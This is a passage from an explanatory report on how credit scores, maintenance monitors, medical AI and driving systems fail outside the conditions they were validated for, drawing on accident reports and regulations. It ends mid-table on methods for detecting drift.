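The plaintiffs alleged that the SafeRent Score did not account for housing vouchers. Their lawyers at Cohen Milstein say that public housing authorities pay an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that rate, a tenant whose rent is $2,000 a month would owe about $540. A score calculated as if the tenant owed the full $2,000 could greatly exaggerate the risk of unpaid rent. The plaintiffs also alleged that landlords couldn't adjust the score for vouchers, and that its use had an adverse impact on Black and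 Hispanic applicants.

SafeRent argued that it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision. The US Justice Department filed a statement supporting the view that the company could be accountable, since its score plays a role in access to housing. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the judge refused to dismiss those claims. The ruling didn't decide whether they were true.

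The two sides then settled for $2.275 million. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts certified the groups of affected applicants for the settlement only. No court found that the score was inaccurate for voucher holders or that SafeRent had discriminated against anyone.

The settlement terms still resemble a written operating envelope. For five years, SafeRent can't include a score, or a recommendation to accept or decline based on one, in its reports on applicants who use vouchers. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't currently receive a publicly funded voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops a new screening score, a third party that the plaintiffs accept must validate it first, according to Fortune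 (2024).

If SafeRent had tested its score only on tenants who paid their own rent, using it for voucher holders would have meant applying it to a new population. Leaving out voucher information would make this especially risky, because the voucher determines how much of the rent the tenant has to pay. A validation study could have shown whether the score performed worse for voucher holders, but the settlement did not establish this.

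### Incentives and policy as the real cause

One could reasonably object that improving the models would have prevented little of the harm, because most of it came from incentives and people's decisions. Mortgage lenders grew careless because they could sell the loans. Congress chose to protect borrowers' credit records during the pandemic, employers chose to check them, and landlords chose to reject voucher holders. On this view, the remedy is better incentives and laws.

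Much of this is right for the subprime mortgages. Rajan and colleagues blame lenders' incentives and say that statistical technique alone can't fix the problem. But the way investors used data helped create those incentives. According to the 2015 version of their study, lenders came to favor loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when other information suggested a worse borrower. The hypothetical lender who rewarded applicants for wearing Oxford shoes had a similar problem.

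There is also some evidence that the people relying on default predictions didn't allow for this. Rajan and colleagues looked at how much loss a pool of mortgages could absorb before its AAA-rated investors lost money. If the rating agencies had foreseen the extra defaults, riskier pools should have been able to absorb more loss. The relationship was weak at best, so the agencies either didn't know that the loans had changed or chose to ignore the change.

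Pandemic relief helped borrowers as intended, but it also changed what credit scores meant, and lenders still had to decide how far to trust them. Lenders could have raised their minimum scores or asked for other evidence of income. Researchers at the New York Fed had publicly questioned the scores in May 2021, before lenders issued many of the riskier cards.

The objection is most persuasive for hiring. An employer can draw the wrong conclusion from a credit report that is completely accurate about missed payments. A more accurate credit model wouldn't help, but asking for evidence that the record predicts performance in that particular job would.

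## What happens when maintenance monitoring meets a fault it was not validated for?

Companies that run helicopters and trains rarely see the failures their monitoring is meant to catch, whereas lenders see enough defaults to eventually measure how wrong a credit model was. A monitoring system can run for years without a particular fault occurring, and not missing a failure in that time is no evidence that it would detect that fault.

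Two Super Puma helicopter crashes, a Sikorsky S-92 accident and the East Palestine derailment show how maintenance monitoring can fail when it meets a fault it was not validated for. The monitors in all four cases used magnets, sensors and numerical limits rather than trained models, but the cases are still relevant because trained models often depend on the same sensors.

### From sensor to maintenance decision

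*Condition monitoring* means judging a machine's health from measurements taken while it runs, so that mechanics can replace a worn part before it breaks. The UK accident investigators Jarvis and Sleight (2011) describe in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* how this worked on one helicopter.

Eighteen sensors measured vibration around the engines, gearboxes and shafts. Software reduced each signal to *condition indicators*, numbers such as the amount of energy in the vibration. Some indicators had amber and red thresholds. Engineers had to watch the part if a reading exceeded the amber threshold and investigate immediately if it exceeded the red one. The alerts appeared only after someone transferred the data to a ground computer, usually once a day.

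Bearings are harder to monitor this way than gears because their vibration is weak, fades quickly with distance, and isn't synchronized with the shaft's rotation. Gear vibration is synchronized, so software can average the signal over many turns to cancel out unrelated noise. Only 18 of the 98 indicators for the part of the gearbox that later failed had thresholds, and all of those were for gears, so engineers could not infer anything about the bearings from a lack of alerts.

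Maintenance changes can also take a monitor outside the conditions it was validated for. In 2007 the manufacturer moved one of the vibration sensors to another part of the gearbox and used a second sensor for its previous measurements. The accompanying software update made this change for gears but not for bearings, so for the next two years the software analyzed some of the bearings using a sensor that was no longer near them.

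### Thresholds and estimates of remaining life

A monitoring system gives a warning when a reading exceeds a threshold, which manufacturers usually set from readings across a fleet. If the threshold is too low, mechanics waste time on healthy parts, and if it is too high, the warning comes late.

Some maintenance models estimate a part's *remaining useful life*, or how many hours it has left. Developers train these models on the sensor histories of parts that eventually wore out. The estimate lets an operator plan a replacement weeks ahead, but its accuracy depends on how closely the part and its workload match those in the training data.

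In a standard engineering formula, a roller bearing's expected life is proportional to 1 / load^(10/3), so 13% more load shortens it by about a third. Suppose a model learned from lightly loaded bearings and has no information about load. It might predict 600 hours for a more heavily loaded bearing that will last 400. This is concept shift, because the same readings correspond to a different outcome.

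A correction for load could fix that error, but not the more basic problem of a part failing in a way the sensors don't pick up.

### The loss of LN-OJF

On 29 April 2016, an Airbus EC 225 LP Super Puma helicopter, registration LN-OJF, was carrying 11 oil workers and two pilots from a North Sea platform to Bergen, Norway. It had been flying level at 2,000 feet for about a minute when a gear in the main gearbox broke. The gearbox seized and burst, the main rotor came off, and everyone on board died. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) reconstructs the accident.

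The gear was one of eight "planet" gears that circle a central gear just below the rotor. Airbus had kept their design from an earlier model, the AS 332 L2, although each gear in the EC 225 carried 12–14% more load. By then, a stricter rule on metal fatigue required manufacturers to consider how existing damage would affect a part. Regulators let Airbus certify these gears under the older rule because the design hadn't changed, according to the FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*. Airbus and the European regulator, EASA, told the Norwegian investigators that the newer rule would have made no significant difference. At the time, neither thought that wear in the bearing could weaken the gear.

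Airbus allowed for the extra load by cutting the gears' operating limit from 6,600 flight hours to 4,400, about the reduction the bearing formula would suggest. Airbus attributed the new limit to its experience with earlier helicopters, but the investigators found no data used to derive it. In any case, the formula estimates when a bearing's surface will begin to wear out, not how a crack will develop after that.

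The inner surface of each planet gear is also the outer track for the bearing's rollers. The investigators think a particle probably got caught in the bearing and scratched a roller, which then damaged the track. A microscopic pit formed in the track, and a crack started from it. The crack grew beneath the hardened surface, turned toward the gear's teeth and split the gear.

All of this took at most 260 flight hours. Before that, Airbus had removed and inspected the gears because the gearbox had fallen off a truck in Australia. The investigators found no physical evidence that the fall had started the crack.

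### Why no warning came

Damage to a bearing track usually makes the metal flake (*spalling*). The gearbox of the helicopter LN-OJF had magnetic chip detectors to catch the flakes, and its designers assumed that a damaged gear would shed enough metal to trigger a warning well before it broke. But the crack in LN-OJF's gear grew mostly below the surface and released few flakes.

The detectors were also poor at catching the flakes that did come off. In an Airbus test, they caught only 12% of the particles from that part of the gearbox. Certification rules required chip detectors but didn't specify what share of particles they had to catch, so nobody had needed to measure this before the helicopter went into service. The investigators also found that the oil cooler trapped the largest particles before they could reach the oil filter, where mechanics might have noticed them.

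Even perfect detectors might not have led mechanics to remove the gearbox. The damaged track had shed about 28 square millimeters of metal before the final break-up, but mechanics had to remove the gearbox only if they collected more than 50 or found a single large particle. If the detectors catch 12% of the metal by area, as they do by number of particles, a gear would have to shed more than 400 square millimeters before they collected 50. Mechanics inspected LN-OJF's detectors six times in those 260 hours and found nothing. The chip warning did not go off until about two seconds after the gearbox began to break up.

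The vibration monitor gave no warning either. A single sensor outside the gearbox covered both stages of planet gears. More than 150 hours of data from before the accident showed no unusual trend, and this gearbox vibrated less than the fleet average, so it would have seemed in good condition compared with others. The Accident Investigation Board Norway concluded that the system could not detect fatigue fractures in these gears.

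The broken gear caused the crash, though better monitoring might have grounded the helicopter in time. This kind of crack was outside the chip detectors' validated operating conditions, because there was evidence that they worked only for bearings that flaked heavily.

Airbus later withdrew gears that used the more highly stressed of its two bearing designs, cut the operating limit for the remaining gears to 1,100 hours, and introduced a magnetic plug that catches about 50% of metal particles. The investigators warned that the plug still couldn't guarantee a warning if the gear shed too little metal, and recommended that Airbus redesign the gearbox to be more robust.

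Airbus could have learned more from the gears that operators had already replaced. Fewer than 10% reached their operating limit, and workshops scrapped the rest after finding dents, corrosion or pitting. As far as the investigators could establish, Airbus didn't cut open any of the gears scrapped at overhaul between 2009 and the 2016 accident, so nobody knows whether some had hidden cracks too.

### The same gear in 2009

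A very similar accident had happened on 1 April 2009, when an AS 332 L2 registered G-REDL lost its main rotor off the coast of Scotland and all 16 people on board died. In that accident too, a planet gear had broken from fatigue.

This time there had been a warning, a metal particle that mechanics found on a chip detector 36 flying hours before the crash. The maintenance manual required them to open that part of the gearbox, but after a misunderstanding with the manufacturer they didn't. The detectors gave no further sign of trouble. One reason may be that a ring of magnets inside the gearbox, meant to stop debris from spreading, probably also kept it away from the detectors.

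Airbus treated the accident as mainly a maintenance error. Operators removed the magnets and inspected the chip detectors more often. These steps made sense if the gear had shed plenty of metal that the detectors or mechanics had missed, but they did little to help detect a failing gear that shed almost no metal.

People disagree about how much Airbus and EASA should have foreseen. Both said that nothing at the time had pointed to a crack that could grow with so little flaking. Investigators had never recovered the piece of the gear where the crack began, so they couldn't establish how it had started. But Jarvis and Sleight had noted that the gear must have flaked less than usual, and had raised the possibility that a crack could grow unseen from a defect inside the metal. This was similar enough to what happened to LN-OJF, though not identical, to justify checking whether the detectors could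 catch such a crack. Airbus did start a test that could have helped, but it was long delayed, and nobody analyzed the results, including the 12% figure, until 2016.

The transfer of the gear design to the EC 225 can't fully explain the LN-OJF accident. G-REDL's gears were in the helicopter they had been designed for, under the lower load, and one of them still broke. The extra load in the EC 225 may have made a crack more likely, but the EC 225 also inherited a weakness in the old design that Airbus hadn't yet understood.

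### The S-92 warning that engineers missed

The Super Pumas' vibration data contained no sign of the fault. Eight months after the loss of LN-OJF, another North Sea helicopter had an accident even though its monitor had recorded a very clear sign of a fault. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) explains how engineers missed the sign.

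The S-92's software compared the vibration energy in the tail rotor gearbox with a baseline of 200 earlier readings from the same helicopter. The ratio of the two was normally about 1, and the limit was 1.75. On 27 December 2016, a bearing in the tail rotor controls began to fail, and the last reading of the day was just over 17.

That evening, an engineer downloaded the data. The main program showed no alerts because this indicator was in a separate tool that didn't raise any. The engineer had to look for high readings on a chart. The chart covered 82 days, and the two highest readings took up less than 0.05% of its width, at the right-hand edge. The vertical scale had stretched to fit them, which pushed the red limit line toward the bottom.

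The engineer noticed that the line was in an odd place, and a colleague came to help. They tried to zoom in by dragging a box across the chart, but dragging in the wrong direction made the tool zoom out. The same movement worked properly in the main program. They decided the software had a glitch. The first engineer meant to tell a supervisor but forgot, and the helicopter went back into service.

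The next morning, the helicopter swung 45 degrees to the right as it lifted off from a platform. The pilots put it down, tried again, found that it responded normally and blamed the wind. A few minutes later, they lost control of the tail rotor while landing on another platform. The helicopter spun on the deck and stopped near the edge, but nobody was hurt. The operator's specialists in Norway spotted the high readings that same day but called only after the accident.

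The sensor and the limit had both worked, so an automatic alert would have helped much more than a more accurate model. Newer software from the manufacturer already provided one, and the operator was testing it at the time. But that software used a limit of 2.5 for this indicator. The manufacturer had raised the limit in 2015 to get rid of false alarms, and lowered it to 1.75 again after the accident. A reading of 17 was far above either limit, but a fault that developed more slowly could have gone unnoticed for longer under the higher one.

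The failure came only about four flying hours after the first high reading, but UK guidance allowed up to 25 hours between downloads. This operator's own limit was five hours, which could still have been too long if the first high reading had come just after a download.

The investigators therefore recommended that European rules require near-real-time analysis, with any high reading available to the crew at least before takeoff and after landing. *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR West Franklin wellhead platform, North Sea* (2026), the investigators' record of responses, shows that EASA declined. EASA argued that it is very difficult to make such a system reliable enough to tell pilots to land immediately, since an emergency landing is itself dangerous. The investigators rated the reply "Not Adequate" because they had deliberately limited the minimum requirement to warnings on the ground.

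EASA's argument is good for alarms in flight but much weaker for a helicopter standing on a platform, where a false alarm would cause a delay and an inspection. In this case, a warning after the first landing might well have persuaded the pilots not to take off again.

### The East Palestine derailment

Railroads have a similar problem with wheel bearings, which can overheat and fail within a few miles. On 3 February 2023, a bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train failed near East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and a fire broke out. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

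Detectors beside the track had measured the bearing's temperature as the train passed. The first found it 38°F above the temperature of the surrounding air. About ten miles later, at Salem, it was 103°F above. The railroad's rules required a crew to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F above air temperature, and to remove the car from the train at more than 200°F above. The Salem reading therefore produced only a low-priority alert to railroad staff, and the crew heard nothing about it. At the next detector, about 20 miles farther on, the bearing was 253°F above air temperature. The crew got an alarm and began to stop the train, but the axle failed before it stopped.

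The NTSB found that the alert from Salem didn't reflect the bearing's true condition. These detectors measure heat from the outside of a bearing, which may be much cooler than the inside. So a reading below the limit was weak evidence that the bearing was safe, especially with 20 miles to go before the next check.

A rule based on how quickly the bearing was warming might have made better use of the same readings. The bearing had warmed by 65°F in ten miles, and at that rate it would pass the 200°F limit before reaching the next detector. According to helicopter monitoring guidance quoted in the Air Accidents Investigation Branch report, the rate of change can often reveal a problem before the level does. But the bearing calculation relies on hindsight about one bearing. A railroad would need to know how many healthy bearings warm that quickly before it could tell whether the rule was practical.

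### Would a trained model have done better?

Investigators were able to test this for G-REDL. Between 2004 and 2009, GE Aviation developed a method called Advanced Anomaly Detection for the UK's aviation regulator. The method learns which combinations of readings are normal across a fleet of healthy gearboxes and flags any that don't fit, rather than checking each indicator against its own limit. In two trials on working helicopters, it detected faults better than the existing thresholds.

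After the crash, the investigators had GE Aviation run the method on G-REDL's data. It found no anomalies related to the broken gear, and the readings for those gears and bearings were well within the normal range for the fleet. Jarvis and Sleight explain that the method can only be as good as the indicators it receives. It can't detect a fault that doesn't change those indicators.

This was one accident, and some of the bearing indicators were invalid because the software used the wrong gear ratios, so a model with better data might have done better. But the manufacturer also reviewed the vibration data for every known case of flaking on the outer track of these bearings, and found no change in vibration in any case. That suggests the main limitation was the sensor's position outside the gearbox, which a better model couldn't have overcome.

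Developers also struggled to find out when the model was right. During the two trials, they couldn't get any workshop reports on gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual vibration or metal particles, so they often couldn't tell whether an unusual reading had come from a damaged part.

Even a correct warning may come too late. A later study for the UK regulator found that the method could detect faults in tail rotors, but probably not until near the end of the flight before the one in which the rotor failed. The warning would help only if someone saw it before the helicopter took off again.

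These failures don't show how often trained maintenance models contribute to accidents, because no trained model was monitoring the machines. Accident reports could also understate the models' role. If a model wrongly predicts that a part has 500 hours left and the part breaks, investigators will find a broken part in the wreckage and look for a mechanical cause first.

Laboratory experiments measure the effect of changed operating conditions more directly. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to identify damage in the bearings of an electric motor from its vibrations. It was almost perfectly accurate under the load it was trained on. Under other loads, its accuracy averaged about 90% and fell to 78% in the worst case, when it was trained on the heaviest load and tested on the lightest. Adjusting the network with unlabeled recordings from the new load raised the average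 to about 96%.

The adjustment more than halved the errors without requiring new labeled examples of damage. But the test was easy in other respects, because the researchers used the same damaged bearings at every load and the damage was artificial. The network never had to recognize a new kind of fault, or one that barely affected the vibrations, as in the Super Pumas.

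## How do regulated industries write down and change an operating envelope?

The Super Puma was required to have chip detectors, but no rule required its manufacturer to record what share of metal particles they caught or which kinds of gear damage they could reveal. Medicine, banking and automated driving have more developed ways of recording the conditions under which a system works. These industries differ most in who checks the record and whether anyone outside the company has to approve a change.

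| | US medical devices | US bank models | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the document covers | Purpose, patients and conditions of use, with test results | Purpose, assumptions and limitations of each model | Roads, speeds, weather, traffic and other conditions |
| Who checks it | The FDA, before sale | The bank's own reviewers or outside experts | An approval authority in countries that apply UN rules; often only the manufacturer in the US |
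| What happens after a change | The FDA reviews significant changes unless it approved them in advance | The bank decides how much to validate again | The authority reviews changes that affect its approval; US manufacturers can often update cars without asking |
| Who answers for use outside it | Mainly the doctor and hospital | The bank | The driver, if the system needs supervision; otherwise mainly the company behind it |

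### Intended use and the medical label

A company that wants to sell an AI imaging device in the US must declare its intended use, and the FDA reviews the evidence for that use before sale. The company must also supply instructions for use, which include how the model performed in the tests that led to clearance, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

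For most hospitals, these instructions are the closest thing to a written operating envelope. But the label can include uses that the evidence doesn't support, as with the devices labeled for children that developers had tested only on adults. The FDA also reviews a product once for the whole country, so its review can't establish whether the product works with a particular hospital's scanners and patients.

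The American College of Radiology therefore advises each practice to test a model on its own data. Local experts should agree beforehand on the performance they would accept, including for particular groups of patients. The practice should then keep a record of the model's version, its purpose, the test results and the rules for which scans it receives, such as whether those include children's scans. A visible record of those rules might have helped the staff who assumed that an adults-only tool had checked a child's scan. However, this is professional advice, and a practice can ignore it.

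### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works well enough for a device that stays the same for years, but a developer may want to retrain a model every few months. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes planned changes to a device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

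The manufacturer writes a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan also explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a new review.

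Suppose a developer has validated a bleed detector on GE and Siemens scanners. Under its plan, the developer might be allowed to add Philips scanners only if the detector, tested on 300 Philips scans from at least three hospitals, finds at least 90% of the bleeds and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of the scans without bleeds. Test pilots expand a flight envelope in much the same way.

The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, so a plan generally can't turn a device for adults into one for babies.

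A plan might have suited Mia, the breast-screening model that recalled far too many women after a software upgrade to the Scottish mammography machines. FDA guidance allows plans that adapt a device to individual sites, so a developer could specify in advance how to recalculate the threshold for new machine software. But a plan covers only the developer's changes to its own device. Someone at the clinic would still have to notice that the mammography machine had changed, and the developer would need enough local cancer cases to set the new threshold.

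Hospitals also need to know when the model itself changes. The American College of Radiology asks manufacturers to notify customers before deploying a new version. Without that notice, a hospital could easily mistake the effect of an update, like the one to the lung-nodule counter, for a change in its patients.

### Model cards and the US health-records rule

Many of the prediction tools that hospitals use, including Epic's sepsis model, never go through FDA review. For these tools, a *model card* can provide some of the information that a label would. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 as a short document that states a model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and test results for different groups and conditions.

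The US government later made something similar compulsory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Under a rule it finalized in 2023, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool since January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to describe what lay outside the envelope, by cautioning users about tasks, situations and populations for which they should not use the tool.

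The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. In October 2026 ONC finalized a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that removes both the 31 items and developers' separate duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The transparency requirement applies until then and will have lasted about two years.

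In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC therefore kept many other requirements it had planned to remove, but still removed the one for model cards.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most of the public comments opposed the change. Some argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label.

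The commenters are right that bedside use is a poor measure of the cards' value, because a team choosing a sepsis model may need the information only a few times, mostly before installation. ONC's argument about the FDA is also weak for tools that the FDA doesn't review. A better measure of the cards' value would be whether hospitals had rejected or restricted any tools because of them.

A card is also only as accurate as the developer's figures. A hospital that trusted Epic's figures for version 1 of its sepsis model would have overestimated the model's performance. But the Michigan researchers could at least check those figures, and a stated definition of sepsis would let a hospital see whether the developer had measured the outcome the hospital cares about.

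After 28 December, hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. They would need to ask again at every model update. A large hospital system could probably insist on this, but a small hospital with no AI specialists might not know what to ask for.

### Bank models after SR 11-7

Banks mostly write and check their own documents. For 15 years they followed SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance tied a model's validation closely to its use. Banks were to keep an inventory of each model's purpose, actual use and any restrictions. People with some independence from the developers were to validate the models, and the bank was to review each one at least once a year.

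The regulators warned that a bank might use a model outside the conditions it was designed for, either deliberately, by applying it to a new product (repurposing) or market (transfer), or inadvertently, because customers or the economy had changed (drift). For example, a bank couldn't assume that the evidence validating a scorecard for car loans also justified using it for credit cards.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which keeps much of this reasoning. Development should generally begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, and validation should generally come before first use. A bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis of the new use and review whether its existing controls can manage the risk. The agencies accept that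 an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In that case the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

A bank also remains responsible for models it buys. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider it sound practice to validate a vendor's model and monitor its results, even if the vendor keeps the code or training data secret. So a bank that lends through a platform like Upstart shouldn't rely only on the platform's description of its model.

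The new guidance is deliberately looser than SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 had no stated size threshold (Management Solutions, 2026). A smaller bank that buys a credit model from a vendor may therefore fall outside the new guidance's main audience. The agencies also say they won't criticize a bank merely for not following the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

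This flexibility has a reasonable purpose, since annual paperwork on a trivial model can take experts away from an important one. But the earlier credit cases show the risk of letting a bank decide when to revalidate. A bank whose model has predicted defaults accurately for four years has little reason to pay for another validation, even if the economy is about to change.

The agencies also define model risk as potential adverse financial consequences. This definition easily covers a bank that loses money because its model underestimates defaults. It fits less well when the model overestimates defaults, because most of the harm falls on the applicants the bank turns away. Fair-lending law can protect those applicants only if they can show that the refusals were discriminatory.

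SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as systems that write text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving", but still expect a bank's general risk management to guide its controls on these tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that the tools are not exempt from supervision. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to solve many of the problems themselves.

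The boundary could be awkward if a bank uses a language model to read applicants' incomes from payslips and feeds them into a scorecard. SR 26-2 would cover the scorecard but not the language model, although a misread payslip would make the score wrong. A careful bank would test the two together, as the agencies' advice on checking the quality of a model's inputs suggests. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

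### The operational design domain in automated driving

In automated driving, the written envelope is called the operational design domain. Engineers commonly sort its attributes into scenery (road types, junctions and lane markings), environmental conditions (weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). For example, a robotaxi company might specify mapped streets in one city at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in snow or dense fog.

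Designers also have to decide what the car will do when those conditions end. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that stay in their lane without the driver having to watch the road. The original 2020 version allowed this only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

A car can sometimes predict when it will leave these conditions, such as at the end of a motorway. It must then ask the driver to take over early enough that it could stop before that point if the driver didn't respond. Roadworks or sudden heavy rain are harder to predict, so the car has to ask when it detects them. If the driver doesn't take over, the car's fallback is to bring itself to a stop, normally starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. A car with no driver has to reach a safe state without help, for example by pulling over.

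In the Thai eye clinics, the fallback depended on patients being able to reach a specialist. The UN regulation does not depend entirely on a person being available, because the car can stop itself even if the driver has fallen asleep. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, but less so than driving on in conditions the car can't handle.

In countries that apply the regulation, an approval authority checks the system before sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. California's 2018 rules for self-driving cars went further. They required companies offering the cars to the public to disclose the cars' operational design domain and certify that the cars could not drive autonomously outside it.

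### A Tesla outside its design conditions

Driver-assistance systems often lack such a restriction. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot combined trained neural networks with conventional software. It could steer and control speed, but the driver had to supervise it. This driver had switched it on about 10 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for most of that time.

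The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with cross traffic, like the one where the crash happened, but that the software let the driver use it there anyway. The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, and named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing factor. It also criticized the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for having no method to verify that manufacturers had built in such limits.

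Tesla had argued that a written domain of this kind doesn't restrict a system that a driver supervises, because the driver decides where to use it. The argument has some merit, since a driver can see roadworks or a new junction that isn't on the car's map. But relying on the driver this way makes their attention the only fallback, and drivers have less reason to pay attention when the system steers well most of the time.

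The NTSB can only make recommendations. In December 2023, after an investigation by NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall, and updated the software with more prominent warnings and extra checks, some of them for use outside controlled-access highways. The update still didn't confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had done enough.

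A medical imaging tool could enforce some of its limits more easily than a car can. Image files usually record the patient's age, so the software could reject children's scans, though doctors and ethicists disagree about whether it should.

### Should hospitals use medical AI off-label?

*Off-label* use means using a medical product for a purpose or population outside its declared use. US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device this way, though the manufacturer can't promote it for unapproved uses. Disputes over off-label use are therefore mostly about what hospitals and professional bodies should allow.

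In its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care tells clinicians to always use an imaging tool as intended, including for the right patients and the right part of the body, and holds them responsible for the diagnosis whatever the AI produces. The American College of Radiology instead expects a practice's legal and compliance staff to advise on off-label uses, so it assumes that some practices will consider them.

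The case for a ban is that nobody knows the tool's error rate, and doctors may not be able to discover it through use. A doctor who prescribes an adult medicine to a child can often see whether the child improves. But if an AI tool misses a small lung nodule, the scan may look as though there was nothing to find. This is a real danger, because adult detectors missed many of the nodules in children. A written warning that the tool is off-label won't help much if the radiologist doesn't know whether the tool misses 5% of cases or half.

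A complete ban on off-label use also has drawbacks. Developers have less reason to pay for validation in small groups of patients because the market is small, so children and people with rare diseases could wait years for a tool labeled for them. In their study of the ethics of off-label imaging AI, Whitney et al. warn that a ban could sacrifice some of its benefits. They prefer a forward-looking approach in which developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients or their representatives share responsibility for making such use safe.

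Sharing responsibility can also let everyone assume that someone else is checking, so the arrangement would need to assign each job to someone in particular. The developer could disclose any results it has for the new group, the hospital could test the tool, and the clinician could decide whether to use it for a given patient. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a 2024 pilot survey of 42 people, who felt strongly that clinicians should be able to justify their decision to use an AI tool. But a clinician can't do so without evidence from the developer or the hospital. The paper doesn't claim that the respondents represent patients or clinicians generally.

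Several conditions for off-label use follow from the professional guidance, although its authors wrote most of them for AI use in general:

- The hospital tests the tool on its own patients from the new group, against a standard it has set beforehand.
- A governance group approves the use. The American College of Radiology would keep the person proposing a new model out of this group.
- The hospital records which patients the tool may and may not be used on, and which version it tested.
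- Clinicians check every output, and patients know that AI is involved. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care asks for both even when a tool is used as intended.
- Staff monitor the results and review any harm that may be connected with the tool.

For models that the FDA doesn't regulate, the American College of Radiology also suggests possible review by the board that oversees research on patients. The same review would make sense for a cleared model used on a new population, since the FDA hasn't assessed the evidence for that use either.

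The first condition is the most important. Hospitals can often meet it without putting anyone at risk by running the tool on stored scans with known diagnoses, as Cavallo and colleagues did with children's scans to test Aidoc's brain-bleed software.

This is much harder for rare diseases. Suppose a hospital has stored scans from only ten patients with a rare condition, and the tool detects the condition in all ten. A tool that misses 26% of cases would have about a 5% chance of doing that (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so the perfect score doesn't rule out a serious problem. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need around 140 cases, which would take 28 years to collect at five new cases a year.

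Hospitals could pool their scans to reach that number sooner, but the scans would come from different scanners and populations, and a good average could hide a failure at one hospital. For the rarest conditions, there may never be enough cases. The decision then depends largely on what happens when the tool is wrong. A miss may do little harm if a radiologist still reads every scan promptly, uses the AI only as a second check, and isn't reassured when it flags nothing. Using the same tool to decide which scans a radiologist can skip would be much harder to justify.

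## How can a departure from the envelope be detected?

A hospital that has tested a tool on its own patients knows only how the tool performed on those patients at that time. Conditions may change the following month, so someone has to keep checking. The methods for doing so differ mainly in what information they need. Checking a model's inputs can give an immediate warning but reveals little about its errors. Comparing its outputs with true outcomes measures the errors directly, but those outcomes may not be known until a year later.

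| What the check needs | Typical methods | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | File checks, out-of-distribution detectors, two-sample tests | Before anyone uses the result | A change in what the same inputs predict |
| Model outputs | Population stability index, charts of alert rates | Days to months | Errors that leave the mix of outputs unchanged |
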